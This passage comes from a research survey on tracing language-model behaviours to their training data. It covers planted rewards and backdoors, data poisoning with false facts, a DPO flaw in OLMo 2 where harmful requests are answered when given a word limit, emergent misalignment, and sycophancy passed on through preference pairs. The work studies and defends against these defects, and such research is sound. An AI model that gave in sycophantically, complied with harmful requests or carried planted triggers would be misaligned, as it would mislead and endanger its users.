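Even a planted cause needs checking, because the model might have learned the behaviour from something else, in this case the warm-up. Nautiyal checked this in an earlier, closely matched setup, in which the bonus applied throughout training. Retraining without the boosted rollouts lowered the share of test prompts answered with QZXBT by 0.350, 0.150 and 0.300 on three seeds, while removing equally many other rollouts at random did not change it on any seed. On seed 0, however, the model retrained without the boosted rollouts still answered about 65% of the prompts with QZXBT, so the warm-up was also partly responsible. Skipping the warm-up might have lowered the share even more, since the bonus would then have had almost nothing to reinforce.

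This is reasonable evidence that the bonus mattered, but the effect sizes are imprecise. There were only 20 test prompts, so a fall of 0.150 is a change in only three answers. The full run on seed 0 must have been close to 100%, so a small effect of random removal might not have shown. The runs also predate the integrity checks that later detected an invalid run, which had silently resumed from an interrupted attempt. The paper does not specify whether the retraining reused the later rollouts (replay) or generated new ones (re-collection), so the figures could describe either.

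### Finding the steps but not the rollouts

Nautiyal first computed one gradient per training step and compared it with the gradient for writing QZXBT, so every rollout in a step got the same score. Precision here is the share of boosted rollouts among the N top-ranked rollouts, where N is the total number of boosted rollouts.

| Ranking by | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the QZXBT gradient | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
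| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Size of the gradient alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Precision was more than four times chance, but ranking the steps by gradient size, without any reference to QZXBT, did better on two of the three seeds.

The explanation is GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. If only one response in a group earns the bonus and the rewards are otherwise equal, the division cancels out the size of the bonus, while groups with equal rewards still contribute nothing. The size of a step's gradient therefore depends largely on how many of its groups had unequal rewards, and the bonus made rewards unequal in the early steps. A large gradient shows that the model was training on something but doesn't identify what it learned. Without the division, which the Olmo 3 developers leave out, a lone boosted response in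 a group of four would have an advantage of 6 in this setup, compared with 0.75 for an ordinary reward of 1, so gradient size might reveal the bonus even more clearly.

Picking rollouts at random from the early window would have done at least as well as any of these methods. Between 43% and 47% of the rollouts in that window earned the bonus, so random picks have a precision of 0.43 to 0.47. Within the window, every method scored within 0.03 of chance, as did random choice. No method could have done much better, because the 16 rollouts of a step share one score, and even a perfect ranking of the steps would have reached only 0.55 to 0.58. The local method of Hu and colleagues scored zero over the whole run because it covers only a late window of rollouts, none of which earned the bonus.

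### Scoring rollouts one at a time

Separating the rollouts within a step requires a gradient for each one. The training logs contained only hashes of the texts, so Nautiyal sampled new groups of responses from the checkpoint at step 100 and tested whether a score ranks responses with QZXBT above those without it in the same group. This is easier to pass than a test of causes. The model was never trained on the new responses, so a good result would show that the scores detect the behaviour, but not that they identify the rollouts that caused it.

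By step 100, between 82% and 93% of these responses contained QZXBT, so the model gave responses without it a lower probability. Ranking responses by fluency (the average log-probability of their tokens) is therefore enough to find the behaviour. On seed 2, a response with QZXBT outranked one without it in 72.4% of pairs when ranked by fluency, 72.1% by gradient size, and 66.9% by similarity to the target gradient, compared with 50% by chance. Any score that correlates with fluency will appear to detect the behaviour.

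To remove this confound, Nautiyal built the target from a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one word. The score of response $i$ is

$$s_i = \cos\big(g_i - \bar{g},\; g_{\text{QZXBT}} - g_{\text{neutral}}\big)$$

where $g_i$ is the response's gradient, $\bar{g}$ is the average for its group, and the other two are the gradients of a sentence with QZXBT and of the same sentence with a neutral word. The final step is to subtract whatever part of the scores a linear function of fluency can predict. These are the resulting shares of correctly ordered pairs, with 95% confidence intervals:

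| | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 0.486 (0.415 to 0.570) | 0.726 (0.655 to 0.787) |
| Seed 1 | 0.624 (0.548 to 0.700) | 0.524 (0.428 to 0.615) |
| Seed 2 | 0.629 (0.573 to 0.688) | 0.737 (0.684 to 0.789) |

Nautiyal had decided in advance that direction would have to beat both chance and size, with an interval no wider than 0.15. None of the seeds met this standard, although seed 1 missed it only because its interval was 0.152 wide.

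A second sample of responses from the same seed-1 checkpoint then gave 0.526 for direction, which is below the entire earlier interval and indistinguishable from chance. That interval reflects only the variation between groups within one sample, so it could not show how much the result would vary between samples or between trainings. The trainings differed widely, with the three final models giving the planted answer to 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. A researcher could therefore have reported that the method works after taking one sample from seed 1, or that it fails after running only seed 0.

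### The signal at the trigger token

One result did hold on all three seeds. Nautiyal took the gradient of the QZXBT token alone, rather than of the whole response, and compared it with a target built from places where the model had written QZXBT. The cosine similarities were 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295. With an artificial target, in which QZXBT stands at the start of a reply, they were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111. The token usually appears mid-sentence, where its gradient can point in quite a different direction than at the start.

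QZXBT is a small part of a long response, so the other tokens can outweigh its gradient in the total. Scoring individual tokens may therefore work better than scoring whole rollouts. But this result doesn't yet trace a behaviour to its cause, since one must already know which token to examine. The model also uses the same row of weights for QZXBT as input and as output, which may make the token's gradients unusually easy to match. Sycophancy would be much harder to trace because it has no single word to look for.

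Another mistake, in an early version of the code, almost affected the results. The code kept only the first 65,536 parameters of each gradient, which cover about 43 entries of the model's vocabulary, and QZXBT wasn't among them. The corrected version gives each parameter's gradient value a random sign and adds it to one of 65,536 sums chosen at random. This approximately preserves the similarities between gradients. Compressing each gradient to 128 numbers would have added noise of about 0.09 to each cosine, nearly as much as the signal on seed 1.

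Nautiyal turns all this into a checklist for anyone who evaluates attribution in reinforcement learning:

- Rank by gradient size alone, and require the attribution method to do better.
- Compare chance with the best achievable score before setting a threshold for success.
- Use the full gradient, and verify that it covers the parameters and tokens behind the behaviour.
- Build the target from places where the behaviour really occurs.
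- Include fluency as a baseline, and control for it in the results.
- Repeat the test with several training seeds and several samples of responses.

The checklist is easier to generalise than the negative result. BehaviorTrace covers one small model, one algorithm and one artificial token. For single rollouts, Nautiyal used one checkpoint per seed and tested only cosine similarity, not TracIn or any method that corrects for curvature. A text search for QZXBT, combined with the logged advantages, would nearly recover the boosted rollouts. The test therefore can't show what attribution would add when the cause doesn't look like the behaviour or is spread thinly over the data, as it can be for sycophancy.

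### Planted causes in supervised training

Gradient methods can find a planted cause in SFT, so the results in BehaviorTrace don't reflect a general failure of gradients. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions and planted a backdoor, a trigger that makes the model give a particular wrong answer in certain contexts. Other training examples contained the same trigger in harmless contexts, with correct answers. Ranking examples by gradient size was barely better than random selection, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.115 against 0.105 (a perfect ranking would score 1). TracIn reached 0.872 when its target was the model's score for the wrong answer, but 0.481 when its target was the loss on the whole response. Removing the top 10% of examples in the better ranking and retraining cut the backdoor's success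 rate from 80.9% to about 5%.

The choice of target mattered just as much when Li and colleagues planted errors in answers or explanations. Targets based on the answer token were much better at finding wrong answers, while a target based on the explanation worked better for mismatched explanations. An investigator therefore needs some idea of which part of a response shows the behaviour. The choice of method also mattered, as three other gradient methods scored below 0.23 on the backdoor with every target. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) likewise reports poor results for gradient methods on a planted backdoor, but nearly perfect results for a method based on the model's internal representations.

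Ranking examples by similarity can also mislead. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations. With Llama 3.1 8B, ranking examples by the similarity of their internal representations scored 0.989 on the same precision-recall measure. The score fell to 0.585 when the harmless data included safe replies to toxic prompts, because these replies resemble the unsafe examples. The score for WildGuard, which classifies the text without using the trained model, barely changed (0.827 and 0.817). If the aim is only to remove unsafe data, such a classifier may be the better tool.

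A classifier can't help when the planted data look ordinary. In another of the benchmark's tasks, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in factual texts, such as Microsoft with Google, so that the model learned false facts. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a keyword search put 31% of the responsible texts in its top 50, compared with 63% for gradient similarity. Representation similarity did as well as gradient similarity without computing gradients.

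Researchers can also remove a suspected cause and see whether the behaviour disappears. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, pretrained small GPT-2 models with and without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical construction or fact. The suspected cause was often not the whole cause. For facts, they removed sentences that mention both halves, such as Warsaw and Poland, and for rarer names they removed sentences that mention either half. Accuracy on facts that Wikipedia supports fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, partly because the removal made some other questions easier to guess. If they had labelled those sentences as the cause without this test, they would have evaluated the attribution methods against incorrect labels.

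They therefore tested influence functions only on items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. In the largest models, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the right construction for phrases such as "there are few", but at most 30% did for reflexives such as "himself". A keyword search found the reflexives every time. For facts, the figure for influence functions was at most 35%. Many of the other sentences were related to the query, and some may have contributed to the behaviour. They trained each model with only one seed, which is a serious limitation given what happened in BehaviorTrace.

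### Planted preferences

The tests in supervised training involve no rollouts. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, come closer to reinforcement learning by testing a reward model, which learns from people's choices between two responses. They altered 6.56% of 15,000 preference labels to favour longer responses and, in a separate experiment, 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. Influence functions found the altered labels better than every alternative tested, including asking GPT-4o. The method needs a validation set made for the suspected bias, for example pairs in which the better response is also short. Human annotators judged 47 of 100 real labels that the method flagged in the unaltered data to be wrong. But the researchers didn't train a language model on the reward model's rewards, so the study doesn't show how much the planted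 bias would have changed one.

*Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) follows a planted preference through reinforcement learning, but its purpose is to detect whether a company has trained on private documents that users supplied. An auditor puts a rare marker into some documents and, when the marker is present, gives better feedback to responses that contain a distinctive pattern, such as a row of emojis. If the company trains a reward model on this feedback and the documents, and then trains a language model on the rewards, the language model should be slightly more likely to produce the pattern when it sees the marker.

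The experiment used 100 language models for each of two datasets, trained with PPO or GRPO, half with the documents and half without. The preference was planted in 1% of the data. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the audit detected 67% of the models trained with documents on one dataset (confidence interval 33% to 77%) and 60% on the other. So the effect of a planted preference can survive reinforcement learning, but it can be too weak to detect reliably in a single model, even for an auditor who knows exactly what to look for. The audit also only tests whether each model was trained with the documents, and can't identify the rollouts that passed the preference on. Of these planted-cause tests, only BehaviorTrace tries to identify such rollouts.

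## Tracing behaviours to fine-tuning and preference data in released models

A few developers publish the checkpoints and data from every stage of training, so outsiders can look for causes that nobody planted deliberately. They take the checkpoint from just before a stage, change some of that stage's data, repeat the stage and measure the behaviour again. The data for SFT and DPO usually exist before the stage begins, so replay and recollection are equivalent within that stage. The main difficulty is choosing which data to change.

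### Harmful requests with a word limit

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a flaw in OLMo 2 7B. The SFT checkpoint refused nearly all the harmful requests in their test. The DPO checkpoint still refused most of them, but when a request included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words, the model complied in about 7% of responses. Standard safety tests can miss this because they tend to use harmful requests without such instructions.

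The DPO data contain 378,341 pairs. Responses came from a pool of 20 language models, and GPT-4o graded them. The highest-graded response became the accepted one, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected one.

To find the pairs behind the flaw, Xiao and Aranguri compare activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes a text. They average these over all the tokens of a response at one layer of the network, written $\bar{a}$, and form two kinds of vector:

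$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar{a}(p, r_{\text{DPO}}) - \bar{a}(p, r_{\text{SFT}}), \qquad v_d = \bar{a}(p_d, r_d^{+}) - \bar{a}(p_d, r_d^{-})$$

The behaviour vector is the activations for the DPO model's response to a prompt $p$ minus those for the SFT model's response. The datapoint vector is the activations for the accepted response $r_d^{+}$ in a training pair $d$ minus those for the rejected response $r_d^{-}$. All the activations come from the SFT checkpoint, even for text the DPO model wrote, so the vectors are comparable. A pair's score is the cosine similarity between its datapoint vector and the behaviour vector. A high score means that the pair pushes the model in the direction its behaviour changed. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses reverses the pair's vector, which flips the sign of its score.

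Their behaviour vector, which they call a probe, is an average over 150 prompts. They started with 8,000 machine-written harmful requests and kept those that drew a harmful response only from the DPO model, and only with a formatting instruction. Adding the vector to the SFT model's activations raised its compliance from 0% to 29% on harmful requests with such an instruction, and had little effect on requests without one. So the vector captures this specific flaw rather than harmfulness in general.

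Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a web version of the same study, describes the pairs at both ends of the ranking. In the top five pairs, the accepted response complies with the prompt and the rejected one refuses. One of these prompts asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the reverse is true. Many of the top-ranked prompts also include detailed instructions on tone and format, which may explain why an instruction of that kind triggers the behaviour.

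### Retraining on the changed data

Xiao and Aranguri then removed the top-ranked pairs, or swapped their labels, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. For comparison, they also ranked the pairs with LESS, a gradient-based method, and with a language model that judged how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after each retraining. With the original data, it was 7.63%.

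| Change to the data | Random pairs | LESS | Model judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3,000 | 6.78 | 3.75 | 3.48 | 5.13 |
| Remove 12,000 | 8.18 | 3.10 | 3.90 | 3.30 |
| Remove 30,000 | 6.67 | 5.78 | 3.61 | 2.86 |
| Swap 3,000 | 7.68 | 6.71 | 6.89 | 6.38 |
| Swap 12,000 | 5.16 | 2.57 | 4.63 | 6.33 |
| Swap 30,000 | 4.96 | 2.51 | 3.73 | 1.66 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, cut the unwanted behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels instead cut it by 78%. Removing random pairs reduced it much less, which is good evidence that the top-ranked pairs helped cause it.

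The evidence that the probe ranks pairs better than the other methods is weaker. The reported confidence intervals, mostly about half a point or less either way, cover only the variation between test prompts. But removing 12,000 random pairs gave 8.18% and removing 30,000 gave 6.67%, so two training runs can probably differ by a point or more by chance. The probe's advantage over the judge at 30,000 removals is only 0.75 points. When 12,000 pairs were swapped, the probe did much worse than LESS and also worse than random choice.

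Even swapping 30,000 pairs at random lowered the rate from 7.63% to 4.96%, nearly half the fall achieved with the probe. Random swaps also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 72.5% to around 68%, about as much as swapping the pairs chosen with the probe. Removing pairs had no clear effect on mathematics or instruction following.

The probe's main advantage is its low cost. Ranking all the pairs took about 12 hours on one H100 processor and cost $30, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the toxicity judge. These figures exclude the search for the 150 prompts, which the probe and LESS both used but the toxicity judge didn't need. For each of 8,000 requests, the search sampled 100 responses with the formatting instruction and 100 without it from each of two checkpoints. A language model then had to grade all 3.2 million responses.

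Xiao and Aranguri also traced the behaviour to the models that wrote the responses. Some of the 20 models wrote far more than their share of the accepted responses near the top of the ranking. When the ranking used each pair's best match among the 150 individual vectors instead of the average, removing all pairs from the worst four models lowered the rate to 1.17%. They report no comparison with removing four other models.

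### Filtering that does no better than chance

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee tried much the same thing on SFT data and mostly failed. They took the base version of OLMo 3 7B, after all its pretraining, and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the official SFT data. To save computation, they trained only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter). They then chose seven behaviours that distinguished the fine-tuned model from the base model, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

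For each behaviour, they ranked all the examples with several methods: a probe, a variant of Xiao and Aranguri's activation method, a language-model judge, and influence functions with the EK-FAC approximation. They then removed the top 10% or 25% of examples and retrained the model. Refusal became less common, but for the other behaviours, removing the top-ranked examples generally worked no better than removing random ones.

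The result for "your feelings are valid" is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the examples (50 out of 25,000) contain such wording, yet removing 2,500 examples chosen for this behaviour did not make the model say it any less. A model retrained on texts with every bold marker deleted also used bold in as many responses as before.

The judge and the probe can find the examples that cause a behaviour when those examples are common in the data. Rosser and Lee tested the ranking methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on this mixture makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Removing the 6,000 examples that the judge ranked highest lowered the rate of such answers from 18.7% to zero, and removing the probe's top 6,000 lowered it to 2.7%. Removing EK-FAC's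 top 6,000 lowered it only to 12.2%, little better than the 13.9% for random removal. Because the planted cause made up half of the data, this test doesn't show that the methods would find a cause that makes up 0.2%.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the base model had already learned most of these behaviours as part of playing an assistant, and that SFT only made it play that role more often. Even fine-tuning the base model on coding problems alone made it start presenting both sides of political questions. The training before SFT had included some data from Tülu 3, which the Olmo developers also used for SFT. For some behaviours, starting the base model's reasoning with "Okay," was enough to close the whole gap to the fine-tuned model.

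Refusal was again different. It did not increase after training on coding problems, but it appeared when Rosser and Lee added the quarter of the SFT examples that their methods had linked most closely to refusal. So these examples taught the model something that the coding problems didn't.

The experiment's small scale limits what it can show about the released model. Only about half of the fine-tuned model's responses were usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 98% for the official SFT model. Much of the measured change may therefore come from the model learning to answer at all instead of rambling, which almost any SFT data would produce. Filtering worked somewhat better when fine-tuning started from an earlier checkpoint trained on less assistant-like data, especially for "your feelings are valid".

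### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a cause in preference data that no search for bad examples would reveal. They asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions that it answered correctly, then objected to its answers, for example by claiming that a textbook said otherwise. The SFT checkpoint switched to a wrong answer in 12% of these conversations and the DPO checkpoint in 32%.

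The preference data contain nothing resembling this. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 of them, each time for good reason. The chosen responses agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones (5.9% and 6.4%). When just one response in a pair accepted a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* draws a similar conclusion about other preference datasets.

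That 2026 paper reports that the preferred responses in three of them validated the user somewhat more on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

Blank and colleagues traced the change to the models that had written the responses. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one, the same pairing used for Olmo 3's reasoning models. In the same test, the larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO rewards making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. If one model writes all the chosen responses and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the log-ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to a response. A model trained on such pairs may therefore pick up any tendency that differs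 between the two, including one that is hard to see in a single response.

To test this, they trained 15 models on the same prompts with different pairs of teachers. The log ratio $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which the chosen and rejected teachers give in to objections, explained 76% of the variance in the students' rates. The student gave in 35% of the time with the original teachers and 0.6% of the time when the chosen and rejected labels were reversed. SFT on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, so the contrast with the rejected responses matters.

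The reversal is strong evidence that these data affect sycophancy. It's less certain that the teachers' own sycophancy is transmitted, because larger models in the study were often both more capable and more sycophantic. The log-ratio may partly reflect the difference in capability.

Filtering failed here too. Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method, removed up to 60,000 and retrained, with little effect on sycophancy. They also tried a method for finding the pairs that would best teach a described behaviour. With OLMo 3's own settings, training on the method's top 25,000 pairs made the model no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones. The increase over random pairs was still less than 3 points with the settings recommended for the method.

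*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that pretraining and SFT largely establish sycophancy and that the preference stage often adds little. It uses different tests from Blank and colleagues and covers several model families, so both findings can be right. Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy fell slightly during the official DPO stage of Tülu 3, whose pairs come from a large pool of models. When they rewrote those pairs with the two Qwen3 teachers, sycophancy more than doubled. Whether preference training makes a model sycophantic seems to depend heavily on which models wrote the responses.

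### Concentrated and diffuse causes

A cause is concentrated if a small share of the data produces most of the effect, and diffuse if many items each contribute a little. The cause of the flaw in OLMo 2 was at least partly concentrated, while the cause of the sycophancy in OLMo 3 appears to be diffuse.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs that together push the model towards some behaviour by 100,000 units. If 1,000 pairs contribute 100 units each and the others nothing, removing the right 1% of the data removes the whole push. Suppose instead that every pair contributes about one unit, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Removing the 10% of pairs ranked strongest then removes only about 19% of the push if the ranking is perfect, and about 13% if the ranking has a correlation of 0.3 with the true contributions. That is barely more than the 10% removed by dropping pairs at random.

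The behaviour may not change even by that much, because its rate can level off well before the model has seen all the data. Blank and colleagues found that about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from the two Qwen3 teachers were enough to produce the full rate of sycophancy. The whole preference set has about 260,000 pairs, so over 70% of it could be removed without any effect. Removing 60,000 pairs leaves at least 65,000 of the Qwen3 pairs, so it could hardly have made a large difference unless those 60,000 caused most of the sycophancy. The filter's failure is therefore evidence against a small set of pairs being responsible, but it doesn't show that the ranking was meaningless.

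The same levelling-off makes individual pairs seem unimportant. If any 75,000 pairs are enough to produce the change, each pair has a leave-one-out effect close to zero, even though the dataset as a whole caused it.

Rosser and Lee offer a different explanation. If the base model already has a behaviour and only needs to be trained into the role of an assistant to show it, the training data need not contain any information about that behaviour. Filtering the data would not work in this case either, but training on unrelated data can distinguish it from a diffuse cause. Training on coding problems was enough to bring out both-sides answers, which suggests that the model had learned them earlier. But reversing the labels on the same prompts nearly eliminated sycophancy in OLMo 3, so these pairs must carry information about it.

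When a behaviour's cause is spread across many training examples, it can help to remove or change something larger than individual examples. The choice of teachers accounted for the sycophancy, but no small set of preference pairs did. If filtering fails, a developer could compare the models that wrote the data, the graders or whole source datasets. This also takes far fewer retraining runs than testing individual examples.

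### Deleting an example or rewriting it

Removing a training example tests what it contributed in its original form. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, asked whether the same examples have more effect if one changes what they teach. They studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the SFT data for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and replaced the responses with ones that either abstain or answer anyway.

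Deleting the chosen examples or giving them extra weight had small, erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and worked no better than doing the same to random examples. Rewriting the chosen examples moved abstention in the intended direction in all four models, and by more than rewriting random examples did.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. The table shows scores on HarmBench, a test of such refusals. The model trained on the original data scored 0.841. The selected examples are those that influence functions had identified as promoting refusal.

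| Change | Selected examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Contrary to expectation, deleting examples that promote refusal did not lower the score more than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight did not raise it. Rewriting them to comply had a large effect, but so did rewriting random examples. On another test of harmful requests, compliant rewrites gave nearly the same score for both groups (0.334 and 0.346), so the new responses probably caused most of the effect there, rather than the choice of examples. Rewriting examples to refuse also made the model much more likely to refuse safe requests that merely sound dangerous.

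Rewriting training data looks more promising than deleting it for changing a model, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the original behaviour. A prompt about an unanswerable question is a good place to teach abstention whether or not the original response taught any. Luo and colleagues make a similar distinction between the two uses of influence scores. The label swaps on OLMo 2 have the same ambiguity, since a swapped pair actively teaches refusal. The removal results are better evidence that those pairs caused the flaw.

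### Predicting what a preference set will teach

Most of these searches begin with a behaviour that someone has already noticed. Xiao and Aranguri also looked for unexpected behaviours by clustering test prompts and training pairs by vector similarity. They found bold titles, longer replies to greetings and compliance with harmful requests, but the method requires a model already trained with DPO, and a person has to interpret the clusters. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) start from the data and predict what a model will learn from it. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, the post-training data for OLMo 3. Their main tool is a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

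They group features that tend to occur together, such as those for religious texts. They also group the preference pairs by the concepts that appear in either response. Within each group of pairs, they measure how much more often a concept occurs in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, then subtract the same difference for the rest of the data. They do this because chosen responses may be longer, and longer responses activate more features of every kind.

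To check the predictions, they ran DPO and compared the model's responses before and after. The predictions explained about 90% of the variance in how much the concepts changed. A second version of the method, for particular kinds of prompt such as speculative physics questions, explained 58% of the variance. Many of these kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so the method may be less accurate for prompts unlike the training data.

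The analysis found preference pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe on standard tests. The analysis also flagged flattering answers to physics questions, questionable fan fiction, and invented links in answers on sensitive topics. Someone could have spotted these problems before training.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress four behaviours by filtering pairs out of the DPO data, but only the invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount. The questionable fan fiction still increased somewhat during DPO after they removed the pairs containing it. They then found a substantially larger cluster of similar texts in the SFT data. Their explanation is that SFT had established the behaviour and that other, related pairs then strengthened it. If so, even a perfect filter on the DPO data would miss part of the cause.

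Formatting was easier to control. DPO on Dolci makes the model use more bold text, tables and emojis, but removing the relevant tokens from training brought their use back close to the SFT level. Rosser and Lee, by contrast, failed to remove bold text from an SFT model. The two experiments differ in many ways, but a plausible reason is that DPO was adding formatting beyond what the model already used, so removing those tokens could stop the increase. Targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too, which suggests that the model partly learns them together.

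Sycophancy may show a limit of this approach. Bhalla and colleagues found few clearly sycophantic pairs in Dolci beyond the physics questions, and on their tests DPO changed general sycophancy only slightly. Blank and colleagues found that training on preference data from the same collection more than doubled sycophancy, including in a model built on Llama 3.1 8B. However, they measured only whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, while Bhalla and colleagues combined several sycophancy benchmarks. Even so, an analysis of visible concepts could easily miss a tendency that appears only when the teachers are compared in situations absent from the data.

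### From preference data to rollouts

An earlier study tried to cover the reinforcement learning stage as well. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on a public set of human preferences, first with SFT and then with either PPO or DPO. Agreement with stereotypes rose by 150% on average, and accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell by 25%. SFT caused most of both changes. To trace such changes to data, they adapted an efficient approximation of influence functions to each training stage, using that stage's own loss.

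Attributing a language model's behaviour to its training data is straightforward for SFT and DPO. For PPO, they say, one can't do this directly, so they score the preference pairs used to train the reward model. Each score estimates how a pair affects the rewards that the reward model assigns to the language model's responses. It doesn't account for which responses the language model sampled during PPO, what rewards they received or how the updates built on one another.

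They summarise each step by dividing every item's score by the largest score and averaging the results, and they read a low average as a sign that a few items drive the change. For example, one score of 100 and 999 scores of 1 give an average of 0.011, while 1,000 equal scores give an average of 1. But the average is also low when positive and negative scores cancel out, so it can't distinguish a concentrated cause from a mixed one. They checked the scores against the observed trends and their own reading of some examples, but they did not remove any data and retrain.

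The later studies leave this gap open because they all change SFT examples or preference pairs that existed before the stage began. None removes a rollout or changes the reward in a reinforcement learning run. Xiao and Aranguri note that their method remains untested for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The method requires an accepted and a rejected response to compute its vectors. One could build something similar from high- and low-scoring rollouts in the same group, but the changed model would then generate different rollouts in the next step.

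The retraining also stops at the end of the stage under study. OLMo 2 went through reinforcement learning after DPO, but the 63% reduction is for the DPO checkpoint. Sycophancy in OLMo 3 stayed stable through the official reinforcement learning stage, but that stage started from a sycophantic model. A less sycophantic checkpoint would produce different rollouts, and training on the same rewards might keep its sycophancy low or raise it again. Testing this would require repeating reinforcement learning from the changed checkpoint.

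## Comparing checkpoints saved between stages

A cheaper approach than retraining is to compare the checkpoints that developers saved between stages. One measures the model's behaviour, its internal activations or its weights at each checkpoint, and assigns each change to the stage in which it happened. If $b_k$ is the measurement after stage $k$ of $K$, then

$$b_K - b_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (b_k - b_{k-1})$$

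Each stage's change is measured from where the previous stage ended, so the changes add up to the total whatever caused them. In the earlier goblin example, this method attributes 8 points to SFT and 30 to reinforcement learning, and the 30 include the whole interaction between the two stages. But the checkpoints come from the real run, with the rollouts the model generated at the time, so comparing them doesn't require choosing between replaying old rollouts and collecting new ones.

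### Following habits and opinions

Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looked for habits that models pick up from accidental patterns in these datasets. The SFT data for Tülu 3 include about 250 examples that reject a question with a false premise, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The finished model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

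Murray and colleagues track a behaviour through training by adding the feature that triggers it to ordinary prompts and measuring how much more often the behaviour appears. For example, Tülu 3 tends to give very short answers in Malay, so they compare its answers to the same questions in English and Malay. Measuring this difference makes the stages easier to compare, because a stage that shortens answers equally in both languages doesn't change the difference.

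Murray and colleagues measured three habits in the 8-billion-parameter model after each of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The habits were giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian, giving code without any introduction when the prompt contains "Write a Python function", and using a certain type of mathematical solution when a question has a long preamble. The later stages sometimes strengthened or weakened these habits but generally did not remove them. Murray and colleagues found no simple way to predict the changes, though three habits are too few to rule out a pattern. They suggest looking for one in what the DPO pairs favour.

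Another habit survived the last stage of Tülu 3's training, even though that stage rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. In one of the model's mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the others. About 65% of the responses in that dataset use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 has no access to Python, so it makes up the library's output, which is often wrong. Adding LaTeX to questions without changing their meaning raised the final model's use of sympy by 50% and lowered its accuracy. Rewarding correct answers discourages a habit only on prompts where the habit appears and leads to mistakes, which may not have happened often enough.

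The checkpoints alone don't prove that SFT data caused these habits, because the base model could already have had them. Murray and colleagues tested whether the data caused another habit, ending solutions to two-part problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appears with 93% of such problems in the data, and models retrained on versions without it never used it. These tests did not repeat the full reinforcement learning pipeline, so they show where the habit came from but not how removing it would have affected the final model.

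In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) also measured many checkpoints within each stage. They asked models 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. Their drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of a stance from the start of a stage to its end. Drift time is the share of the stage's steps that pass before this probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value.

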